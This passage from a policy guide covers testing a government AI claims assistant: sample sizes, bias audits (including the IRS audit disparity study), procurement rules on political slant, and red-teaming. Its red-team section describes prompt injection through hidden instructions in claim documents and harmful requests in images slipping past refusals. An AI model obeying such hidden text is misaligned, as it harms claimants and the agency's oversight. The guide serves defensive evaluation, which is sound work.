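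All of these tests cover the software alone, but the agency will deploy software and officers together. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Reality Check* (2025) that this is the biggest weakness of benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. A benchmark can show how often a model gives an accurate answer, but not how people interpret the answer or act on it. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how much results change when people use the software. If the claims assistant is wrong on 5 percent of claims and officers catch half of those errors, 2.5 percent of claims will still be wrong. If automation bias leads officers to miss things they used to notice, officers using the assistant could do worse than officers alone.

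The agency can measure this by randomly assigning test claims to officers with and without the assistant, under normal time limits and caseloads. Officers who know they are in a test will probably be more careful than usual, so the results may be somewhat better than in ordinary work. The agency can also run the assistant on incoming claims for a few weeks without showing anyone its recommendations. This affects no claimants and lets the agency see how well the assistant handles this month's files as well as last year's.

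None of this takes much time by the program's standards. At 30 minutes a file, two investigators who both read all 800 claims need 800 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours officers spend on files each year.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose the agency tests the assistant on 200 randomly chosen claims and it gets 10 wrong. The sample error rate is 5 percent, below the pass mark of 8 percent, but a different 200 claims might have produced 6 errors or 15. A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result. At the usual 95 percent level, the range contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests.

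One good method for error rates is the Wilson interval. If p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of claims, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 errors in 200 claims, the interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.0 percent, or roughly 1,400 to 4,500 wrong recommendations a year. Because 8 percent lies inside the interval, the agency has not shown whether the assistant meets the pass mark. A simpler textbook formula gives 2.0 to 8.0 percent, so the result would depend on rounding. That formula is less dependable when errors are few. The agency should name its method in the test plan so that nobody can choose between the two afterward.

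To pass a test of 200 claims, the assistant could make at most eight errors. Even with a true error rate of 5 percent, it would pass only about a third of the time. A small test therefore often fails good systems, and it also provides little information about bad ones.

| Claims tested | Most errors allowed to show a rate below 8% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 33% |
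| 400 | 21 | 65% |
| 800 | 48 | 91% |

A program office that wants its assistant approved has good reason to ask for the larger sample. An agency can also test 200 claims first and add more if the result is unclear, but it needs to plan for this in advance. If it just keeps adding claims until the interval falls below 8 percent, it will pass too many bad systems.

The baseline is uncertain too. Suppose that officers working alone got 16 of the same 200 claims wrong. That is an error rate of 8 percent, with an interval of 5.0 to 12.6 percent. Because the officers and the assistant judged the same claims, the agency can compare them more precisely by looking only at claims that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose both were wrong on 7 claims, the assistant alone on 3, and the officers alone on 9. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur by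 chance about 15 percent of the time. The assistant made fewer errors, but this is still weak evidence that it is more accurate than the officers.

Some failures, such as a summary that invents an admission of fraud, are serious enough that the agency hopes to see none. Suppose that experts check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no such failure. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean summaries would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. So the agency can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean summaries gives approximately the same bound. But 1 percent of 50,000 claims a year is still 500 people. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent, or 50 people, would take about 3,000 clean summaries.

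Finding no failures in 300 tests is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. It is weaker still if staff picked the 300 cases by hand, because the calculation only works for a random sample.

### When claims or models change

These intervals account for chance in drawing the sample, but not for a change in who files claims. If the assistant is wrong on 3 percent of online claims and 15 percent of paper ones, and one claim in six arrives on paper, its overall error rate is 5 percent. If a hurricane then knocks out internet access across several counties and half the claims arrive on paper, the error rate rises to 9 percent, even though the software hasn't changed and the original test was sound.

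The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a model that assessed storm damage from aerial images. FEMA officials told GAO that the model had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart, and that they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions it hadn't been trained on. They didn't document what they had told the vendor, so a FEMA team using the same contract elsewhere might never have learned of the problem. Homeland Security has since reported that the tool is no longer in use.

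The claims agency can prepare by reporting error rates for each major type of claim as well as overall, then recalculating the overall rate when the mix of claims changes. This only works for types that were in the test. If Congress creates a new benefit for gig workers, the old results will be almost no use for predicting how the assistant will handle their files.

A new model also breaks the link. If the vendor replaces the model behind the assistant with one that scores higher on every public benchmark, the new model may well handle claims better too, but it could also be more likely to flag an unexplained gap in work history as suspicious. None of the 300 clean summaries came from the new model, so they can't bound its failure rate. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. The definition covers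 changes to the context or purpose of use as well as to the software. If the agency began using the assistant's recommendations to decide which claims to pay first, it would need a new test even with the same model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, runs a platform called USAi that offers several companies' models. Its officials told GAO that they test the leading models' performance and compare results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The claims agency could do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping a few hundred claims, with the experts' answers, and running each new version on them. It would need to replace some claims regularly, since the vendor may gradually adjust the product to do well on a fixed set.

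### Testing without access to the model

An agency that buys a commercial assistant often cannot inspect the model or its training data. It must then use a substitute for inspection, such as either of the two OMB suggests, but both leave something unknown.

| Method | What the agency can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Query the service | Error rates on its own claims, consistency between runs, and how officers use the output | What the model was trained on, why it makes a particular error, and whether the vendor will change it next month |
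| Give the vendor test data | Error rates on its own claims, if the vendor runs the test as agreed | All of the above, plus whether the vendor used the same version and settings that officers will get, ran the test only once, or corrected outputs by hand |

Querying is better when possible. The agency controls the sample, can repeat any run, and can have officers use the system. The main obstacle is that claim files contain medical and financial details, and some agencies forbid staff to enter such information into commercial AI tools. GSA and Homeland Security, for example, limited these tools to public information, according to GAO's 2025 review. The claims agency would need a secure version of the service to run a realistic test. Made-up claims avoid the problem, but someone has to write them, and they are usually tidier than real ones.

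The vendor-run test is hard to reconcile with OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22. According to GAO, the memo says that the data for an independent evaluation should be as close as possible to the data in actual use and should not be accessible to the vendor, but a vendor needs access to the claims to run the assistant on them. The agency can reduce the conflict by sending the files without the experts' answers and scoring the results itself. It can also withhold a second sample from the vendor and query the service with those claims later. An error rate of 2 percent on the vendor's run and 9 percent on the withheld sample would be a reason to doubt the vendor's testing.

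In its advice on buying AI, OMB also encourages agencies to check for "overfitting to known test data". A model that has learned from the test cases can pick up accidental patterns in them, look accurate in the test, and then do badly on new cases. Published benchmark scores can mislead for the same reason, because the questions may have been in the training data. Schwartz and colleagues add that benchmarks rarely define adequate performance for a particular policy setting. A high score may justify shortlisting a vendor's product, but the agency still has to test it on claims.

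Neither method reveals much about what causes errors. If the assistant wrongly flags 10 claims, the agency can look for what they have in common, then change one detail at a time and run them again. If a flag disappears when the agency removes a second address, that is fairly good evidence that the address mattered. The assistant's own explanation of its recommendation is weaker evidence, since a language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer.

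### The résumé screening error at ICE

In the fall of 2025, during a hiring surge, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort recruits into two training tracks. Recruits who had already worked as law enforcement officers took four weeks of online training. The rest were supposed to take an eight-week in-person course at a federal academy in Georgia. NBC News reported in January 2026, citing two officials, that the tool had put many recruits on the wrong track, an account repeated in The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*.

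The tool put everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" on the shorter track. That included people who had been other kinds of officers, and people who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer. It flagged most of the new applicants as experienced, although many had never worked for a police force or federal law enforcement agency. ICE began reviewing résumés by hand and calling recruits back for the longer course. The officials did not know how many recruits had missed training or how many had already started making arrests. They said field offices give recruits more training before sending them out, and that those affected had probably received it.

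Checking a small random sample of résumés would almost certainly have caught this. No one has published the tool's error rate, but it must have been high, because the tool flagged most applicants and many of them were inexperienced. Even if it had misplaced only one applicant in ten, a check of 30 résumés would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If it had misplaced a third, checking 10 would have had a 98 percent chance. A reader would probably also have spotted the cause, since "I hope to become an ICE officer" clearly doesn't describe police experience.

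Finding this error depends on testing with real applications. If testers had gathered 50 résumés from former police officers and 50 from teachers and accountants who had never applied to ICE, the word "officer" would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, and the tool might have scored close to 100 percent. The teachers and accountants would have had no reason to write that they hoped to become an ICE officer, as applicants do. Someone also has to read the résumé itself, because a checker who saw only the tool's label would have found nothing wrong.

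The same 30 résumés would have had only about a 26 percent chance of revealing a subtler fault, such as misplacing one applicant in a hundred. Before the claims agency pays for a test on 800 claims, it should have someone read 30 outputs next to the original files, which takes a couple of days and will expose the crudest errors. If the reader finds none, the agency has reason to go on to the full test, since 30 outputs can miss subtler faults.

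It isn't clear what testing ICE did, or even what the tool was. If it only searched for a word, it was rule-based software, which OMB's memo doesn't cover, and ICE could have skipped every minimum practice. If it was AI, OMB would have presumed it was high-impact because it was used for federal hiring, though agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices.

Homeland Security's inventory, published about two weeks after the NBC story, lists an ICE "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) could not establish whether this was the tool that failed. Its listed start date is January 2026, after the error the previous fall, so it may be a replacement. ICE labeled it high-impact and started using it while the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment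 and independent review were all unfinished. ICE had retired the tool by July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a test result contributed to that decision.

### Why agencies find this difficult

Agencies have adopted generative AI faster than they have learned to evaluate it. GAO's 2025 review found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Of the 12 agencies GAO asked about problems, eight had trouble getting technical resources and six had trouble hiring or training people with the right skills. Defense Department and NASA officials said some users don't understand how these systems produce their results and can feel a "false sense of certainty" about those results. If officers at the claims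 agency feel the same false certainty, a test of the software alone will overstate how many errors they catch.

In the 2026 review, officials at all five agencies that GAO examined said they struggled to choose methods for evaluating AI, both before and after signing a contract. NIST officials explained that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because the services are so varied and complex. This is a problem for GSA, which has to compare models for the whole government, but less so for the claims agency, which only needs to know whether one assistant can handle one kind of file. The agency can find out much of that with a random sample and two investigators.

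People with technical expertise are harder to find. VA's Automated Decision Support project uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims. It is probably the closest real counterpart to the claims assistant in GAO's review. VA officials said they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. An agency in that position may end up relying on the vendor to define a good result.

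A contract can also leave an agency unable to require tests. FEMA was short of time, so it used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool for helping communities write disaster plans. Officials then found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Defense Department's Maven program, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, started without well-defined requirements, and officials could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered. Maven's managers later gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger ones. They are also writing performance requirements into the next round of contracts. The claims agency should put the pass mark, the right to test and a duty to announce model changes into its contract from the start.

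GAO relied mostly on interviews and on 13 purchases that it did not select as a representative sample. This evidence shows what officials find hard, but GAO did not measure how often federal AI systems give wrong answers. Agencies often keep little record of what they learned. VA wrote down no lessons from SoKat, even though it had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing veteran suicide. GAO recommended that VA, GSA, Defense and Homeland Security require staff to collect such lessons, and all four agreed.

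## Testing for bias

An overall error rate can hide worse results for some groups of people, just as it can hide worse results for paper claims. An assistant that is wrong on 5 percent of all claims might be wrong on 14 percent of claims from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, so the agency has to calculate error rates for each group. Federal policy also uses "bias" to mean political slant, which needs different tests and which OMB addresses mainly through vendor contracts.

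### What agencies must check for each group

OMB told agencies in M-24-10 to compare demographic groups. The table shows how much of that OMB kept in M-25-21.

| | M-24-10 (rights-impacting AI) | M-25-21 (high-impact AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Data on legally protected groups | Document its use in the impact assessment | Describe it in the data summary, when applicable |
| Proxies | Assess whether the model could use other details as stand-ins for a protected trait | No specific duty |
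| Comparing groups | Test in real-world conditions for significant disparities in performance | No specific duty |
| Reducing harm | Mitigate disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity | Describe planned measures against expected harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| After launch | Monitor specifically for discrimination | Monitor for adverse effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
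| If mitigation fails | Stop using the AI for decisions | Stop using the AI |

An agency could arguably comply with M-25-21 without comparing error rates between groups. It could report that its data have no field for race, list discrimination as a possible harm and promise to watch for complaints. The independent reviewer should object, because OMB still counts discriminatory outputs among the risks of AI and an agency can't plan sensibly for a risk it hasn't measured.

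The change in wording also matters because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against neutral practices that have unequal effects. An official could now read "unlawful discrimination" quite narrowly, while "harmful bias" in the older memo covered unequal effects whether or not they broke the law.

The lighter approach has some merit. Civil rights law applies regardless of what OMB writes, many agencies don't collect data on race, and comparing groups requires large samples. A full comparison may be impossible for a tool that affects a few dozen people a year, but skipping it is hard to justify for a tool that could send thousands of people to investigators.

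### Choosing groups and finding out who is in them

The claims agency should choose its groups before it sees any results. Race, sex, age and disability are obvious candidates because federal law protects them, and the agency has practical reasons to add people who file on paper or use an interpreter. It shouldn't add every possible group, because if it makes 20 comparisons and the assistant treats everyone alike, on average one will still look statistically significant.

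The agency also has to decide which error to compare across groups. The false positive rate is the natural first choice because a needless fraud check hurts an honest claimant, while a missed fraud costs the program money but doesn't hurt the person who committed it. The summaries need a separate comparison because the assistant might leave out helpful evidence more often when a letter is in Spanish.

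Finding out who belongs to which group can be harder. The agency probably knows claimants' ages and may know their languages, but it may not know their race. It could survey a sample of claimants voluntarily, although people who answer may differ from those who don't. It could also match claims to another agency's records, or estimate race from names and addresses. Lawyers and privacy staff should approve the method first, and the agency should keep the results from both the officers and the assistant.

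An estimate starts from the makeup of the population. Suppose 12 percent of claimants are Black. If a claimant's surname is four times as common among Black people as among others, the probability that the claimant is Black rises to about 35 percent. If Black people are also five times as likely as others to live in the claimant's neighborhood, it rises to about 73 percent. Analysts can then count the claim as 0.73 of a claim from a Black person and 0.27 of a claim from someone else, without labeling the claimant as either. The calculation assumes that surnames and neighborhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true, so analysts should check their estimates against people who have reported their own race.

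### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the assistant is wrong on 5 percent of one group's claims and 8 percent of another's. The agency wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80 percent power, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases it needs from each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

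This gives about 1,060. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of claimants, the agency would need to draw about 10,600 claims at random to include that many from the group. About 9,500 of those claims would come from everyone else, which makes the comparison more precise than the agency asked for, so about 7,000 claims would probably be enough. Both numbers are far larger than the 800 claims that were ample for the overall error rate.

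Drawing the two groups separately reduces the sample to 2,120 claims, 1,060 from each group. Two investigators who both read every file would spend 2,120 hours in total, compared with 10,600 hours for the full random draw. If the agency also wants an overall error rate, it must weight the results, because the smaller group will make up half the sample.

If the agency splits its existing test of 800 claims by group, only 80 will come from the smaller group. Four errors among them would give an error rate of 5 percent, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 12 percent. A test this size would usually miss the gap between 5 and 8 percent. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" therefore means very little unless the agency also reports how large a difference the test could have detected.

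A full year of claims may be too few to compare rates of missed fraud. The smaller group files 5,000 claims a year, and if 2 percent warrant a fraud check, that is 100 claims. Even if investigators knew the right answer for every one, the agency could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as a miss rate of 33 percent for this group and 20 percent for everyone else. It would have to combine several years of data or acknowledge that it can't tell whether a smaller gap exists.

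The agency needs to make the same comparison for its officers. If they now flag honest claimants from one group at three times the rate of others, and the assistant does so at twice the rate, the assistant is an improvement, but still not a satisfactory one. If officers flag honest claimants from both groups at the same rate, the assistant's twofold disparity is a reason not to use it.

### Looking for the cause

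An easy first test is to run each file through the model twice, changing only the claimant's name. If the recommendation changes more often when the name suggests a particular ethnicity, the name is affecting the model's output. The agency needs no data on anyone's race for this test, and can run it on thousands of files because investigators don't have to judge them.

Changing the names on files can't detect differences that come from the rest of the file. Suppose the assistant treats gaps in work history as suspicious, and one group does more seasonal work. Its members would get more fraud checks whatever names were on their files. To find this, the agency has to study the wrongly flagged files as it would for any other error, but separately for each group. It can then tell the assistant to ignore gaps that match a growing season, and run the files again.

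### Why a system can't be equal on every measure

Reasonable measures of fairness can disagree, however carefully an agency tests. Suppose an AI assistant reviews 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 100 are fraudulent in Group A and 200 in Group B. It catches 80 percent of the fraud in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each. The groups are equal on those two measures, but the assistant wrongly flags about 9 percent of the honest claims in Group A and 20 percent in Group B.

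| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 900 | 800 |
| Frauds flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

An investigator would see no difference between the groups, because a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. But an honest person in Group B is more than twice as likely to face a fraud check as one in Group A.

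This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who studied tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the measures are tied together:

false positive rate = (r ÷ (1 − r)) × ((1 − v) ÷ v) × c

Here r is the share of claims that are fraudulent, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of fraud that the system catches. For Group B, the false positive rate is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 0.8, or 20 percent. If v and c are the same for both groups but r differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the system's flags are never wrong or it catches no fraud.

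Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that 30 percent of the people in each group who score 30 percent turn out to be positive cases. They also wanted the average score of actual positive cases to be equal across groups, and likewise the average score of actual negative cases. No scoring system can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or every group has the same share of positive cases (the base rate).

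The two measures protect different people, so more testing can't settle which one to relax. Equal false positive rates protect honest claimants, while equally reliable flags give investigators the same grounds for suspicion whoever the claimant is. An agency could lower Group B's false positive rate to 8.9 percent by requiring stronger evidence before flagging its members, and would then flag about 89 fewer honest people. If the stricter standard cut the share of fraud caught to 60 percent, the agency would also miss 40 more frauds. It would also be treating identical claims differently because of the claimant's group, which may be illegal.

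A more accurate assistant would ease this conflict, so the agency should look for one before it argues about thresholds. If a gap remains, the official who accepts the risk should choose which measure to prioritize, rather than the vendor or a data analyst. For the claims assistant, the false positive rate deserves the most weight because a wrong flag can delay money that someone needs for rent. The agency should also report the other measures in its assessment so that readers can see what it gave up.

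The agency also needs to check the base rates. If officers have investigated Group B twice as heavily in the past, the records could show twice as much fraud in Group B even if the groups cheat equally. The agency would then attribute the unequal false positive rates to a difference that its own past decisions created. Only investigations of randomly chosen claims can show whether the groups' fraud rates differ, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already does something similar with tax returns.

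### Racial disparity in tax audits

In January 2023, researchers reported that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though the agency doesn't ask taxpayers for their race or use it as an input when choosing whom to audit.

The work grew out of President Biden's 2021 order on racial equity, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI (2023), Treasury economists worked with Stanford's RegLab, a research group, and let it analyze anonymized tax data. The research team also included an IRS employee. Elzayn and colleagues published the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

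Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They used each taxpayer's first name, last name and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They estimated the racial disparity in audits in two ways.

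The first method weights each return by the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. It gave audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. It tends to understate the gap because some Black taxpayers have low estimated probabilities and count mostly toward the other group. The second method, which fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1, gave a gap of 1.34 points. It tends to overstate the gap because names and neighborhoods are also correlated with things like income. The true gap should lie between the two estimates.

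The team checked this reasoning by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people had reported their own race. The two methods erred in the expected directions, and records from six other states gave similar results. Treasury staff did the North Carolina matching in a separate, firewalled environment and left out all information about voting and party, an arrangement that a claims agency could copy.

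In the main calculation by Elzayn and colleagues, about 70 percent of the racial gap in IRS audit rates comes from unequal audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. In 2014, Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims but faced 43 percent of the audits, The Washington Times (2023) reported. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* noted that the IRS was known to audit EITC claimants more often than others, and that these claimants are disproportionately Black. This accounts for only about a fifth of the gap, although the split varies with the method of calculation. Outsiders had long suspected a disparity, but public data led them to think this was the main cause.

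The IRS used a program called the Dependent Database to choose about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited. The program combines rules with risk scores and picks returns without human review. To find out why the results were so unequal, Elzayn and colleagues needed data on people the IRS would not normally have audited, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns. They then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. Every row in the table is based on the same overall audit rate for EITC claimants, about 1.45 percent.

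| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment from any source | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses when the algorithm's goal changes. An algorithm that looks for overclaimed credits finds many mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim. These mistakes are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, probably in part because of lower marriage rates and rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. An algorithm that looks for the most unpaid tax finds people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black.

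The goal of finding the largest overclaims explains only part of the disparity in audit rates. Selecting claimants by their actual overclaims would mean auditing Black claimants at 1.9 times the rate of others, but selecting them by predicted overclaims raises the ratio to 2.6. The researchers suggest that the available data, such as custody records, may predict errors less well for some groups than for others.

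The IRS had reasons for its choice. An estimated 25 percent or so of EITC payments are improper, and the White House has designated the credit a high-priority program for reducing such errors. Audits by mail are also cheap. An EITC audit costs about $23, or about $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Pursuing total unpaid tax would find more money but would make EITC audits cost nearly ten times as much, so the IRS might have to do fewer of them.

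In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own early findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. That September, he announced a substantial cut in mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits, and changes to how the agency selects EITC returns. The researchers found similar disparities in several years from 2010 to 2018, but their data end there, so checking whether these steps narrowed the gap would require repeating the calculation on newer returns.

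The ordinary checks would have missed this disparity. Swapping names on a return would have changed nothing because the system didn't use them, and a data summary like the one OMB now requires could accurately have reported no information about race. Researchers could see the pattern only after they combined confidential records of individual audits with random audits and an estimate of race, which the IRS didn't have. The claims agency has equivalent records and can produce the other data, so it can run this test without waiting for a request from university researchers.

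The agency should also examine what it tells the assistant to find. Searching for "claims with missing documents" would send different people to investigators than searching for "claims likely to cost the program the most", even though race is not part of either instruction.

### Political slant in language models

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as Harper (2026) quotes the order in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

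Supporters of the order reasonably worry that thousands of officials may use the same model and few could tell if its developer had tilted the answers. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. OMB Director Russell Vought described the follow-up memo, M-26-04, as "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

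In that memo, OMB relies mostly on documents from vendors. Agencies must request at least four things:

1. the policy on acceptable uses of the model
2. summaries of how the developer trained and tested it, often called model cards
3. guides for users
4. a way for users to report answers that break the principles

If the use calls for it, an agency can ask the vendor for more information, including the hidden instructions that steer the model's answers, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, but sets no passing score. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, then compare the tone and length of the answers and how often the model refuses.

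The memo covers every language model an agency buys, for any use, except in national security systems. A tool for drafting press releases therefore falls under the rules on political slant, even though none of the seven minimum practices apply to it. OMB also tells agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies need to add the terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts.

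Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendor self-evaluation is also a problem in reliability testing. OMB takes into account that many agencies buy through resellers who know little about how the developer trained the model, and it advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output.

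In October 2026, the Pentagon issued templates for putting these rules into contracts. Harper reported that compliance is mandatory but that military departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

GSA wrote several drafts of its own contract clause. Jenner & Block noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that the June 2026 draft would have let the government test models without warning, on benchmarks it need not disclose in advance. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to that draft.

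The final version took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The claims assistant would fall under the clause if the agency bought it through GSA.

GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable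 for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25 percent of the affected order.

*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcoming the cuts and saying that they show how "unworkable" the requirement was. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects to the phrase about ideological content, which "could mean very different things to different people". Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that officials still had some room to pressure vendors for political reasons, but less than under the drafts.

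The final clause is better than the drafts because it focuses on behavior that agencies can test. For example, an agency can give a model a question with conflicting evidence and check whether the answer mentions the conflict. Testing for "ideological content" would first require someone to decide which views count as ideological, and administrations will differ on that. Vendors still have to supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, because GSA can't cancel the president's order.

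For the claims assistant, truth-seeking is a more useful principle than political neutrality. The agency could add an undated doctor's letter, or two letters that contradict each other, to some test files and check that the problem appears in the summary. Political neutrality will seldom come up, since officers won't ask the assistant about elections, but some claimants will have worked for a campaign or a party. The agency could change the party's name in those files and see whether the recommendation changes.

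Another term in GSA's clause helps with both kinds of bias. Will reported that a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases biased output or makes a model less truthful. The claims agency shouldn't rely on this term alone, because a vendor that has never seen the agency's claims can't know whether a new version flags one group more often.

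## Running an internal red team

The tests so far have used ordinary claims. A red team writes claims meant to make the assistant fail, and it may also find failures that nobody had thought to measure. M-25-21 doesn't require a red team, so the agency must decide how much effort to put into one. Six people working for a week is 240 hours, less than a third of what two investigators need for the 800-claim accuracy test.

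Much of the published advice comes from companies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works. The team had completed more than 80 exercises on over 100 AI products by October 2024. A claims agency has fewer specialists and only one product to test, but it can follow much the same steps.

### Setting the scope

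The agency first decides whether to test only the language model or the whole system, which includes the upload page, the scanning software, the claims database and the officers who read the output. Testing the model alone costs less, and agencies that use the same model can share the results. But an attacker can also get in through other parts of the system. In one Microsoft exercise, the team found that a malicious video file could give an attacker access to a service's internal resources. The fault was in an outdated video-processing component, not the AI model. *AI Red Teaming*, from Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats AI systems as software that needs the same safety and security checks as any other.

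The claims agency should test the whole system, mainly because claimants send in scanned letters and forms rather than typing into a chat window. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that reads both text and images, and found that it usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the request was inside an image. A test that used only typed text would have made that model look much safer than it was. The agency should also include the officers in the test, because an invented fact does less damage if they routinely catch it.

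The agency also has to choose which version to test. Testing an early prototype leaves time to redesign it, but some findings will be out of date once the developers add safeguards. Testing the finished product covers what officers will actually use, but acting on the findings may delay the launch. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off and bases the choice on the goals of each exercise.

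Organizations tend to test late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a finding that questions the basic design is very unwelcome. The claims agency could test the prototype for a day or two and use the rest of the week to test the version it plans to launch.

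### Listing the harms

Microsoft's team starts with a harm and works backward to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts with a list of attacks can easily spend its time on ones that would never hurt anyone.

The list should cover accidents as well as attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it, although most research assumes an attacker. For the claims assistant, the agency might choose five kinds of failure:

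| Failure | Who might cause it | How the team looks for it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | A dishonest claimant, or anyone else whose letters end up in the file | Run the same claim with and without the hidden text | The recommendation or summary follows the hidden text |
| Invented facts | Nobody on purpose | Use messy files whose contents the team knows well | The summary states something the file doesn't support |
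| Missing evidence | Nobody on purpose | Move one important letter around in a long file | The summary leaves the letter out |
| Effect of a name | Nobody on purpose | Change only the name, in files where the decision is close | The recommendation changes more than it does between repeat runs of the same file |
| Another claimant's details | A curious officer, or a fault in the database | Plant made-up details in one claim, then ask about another | Any of the planted details appear |

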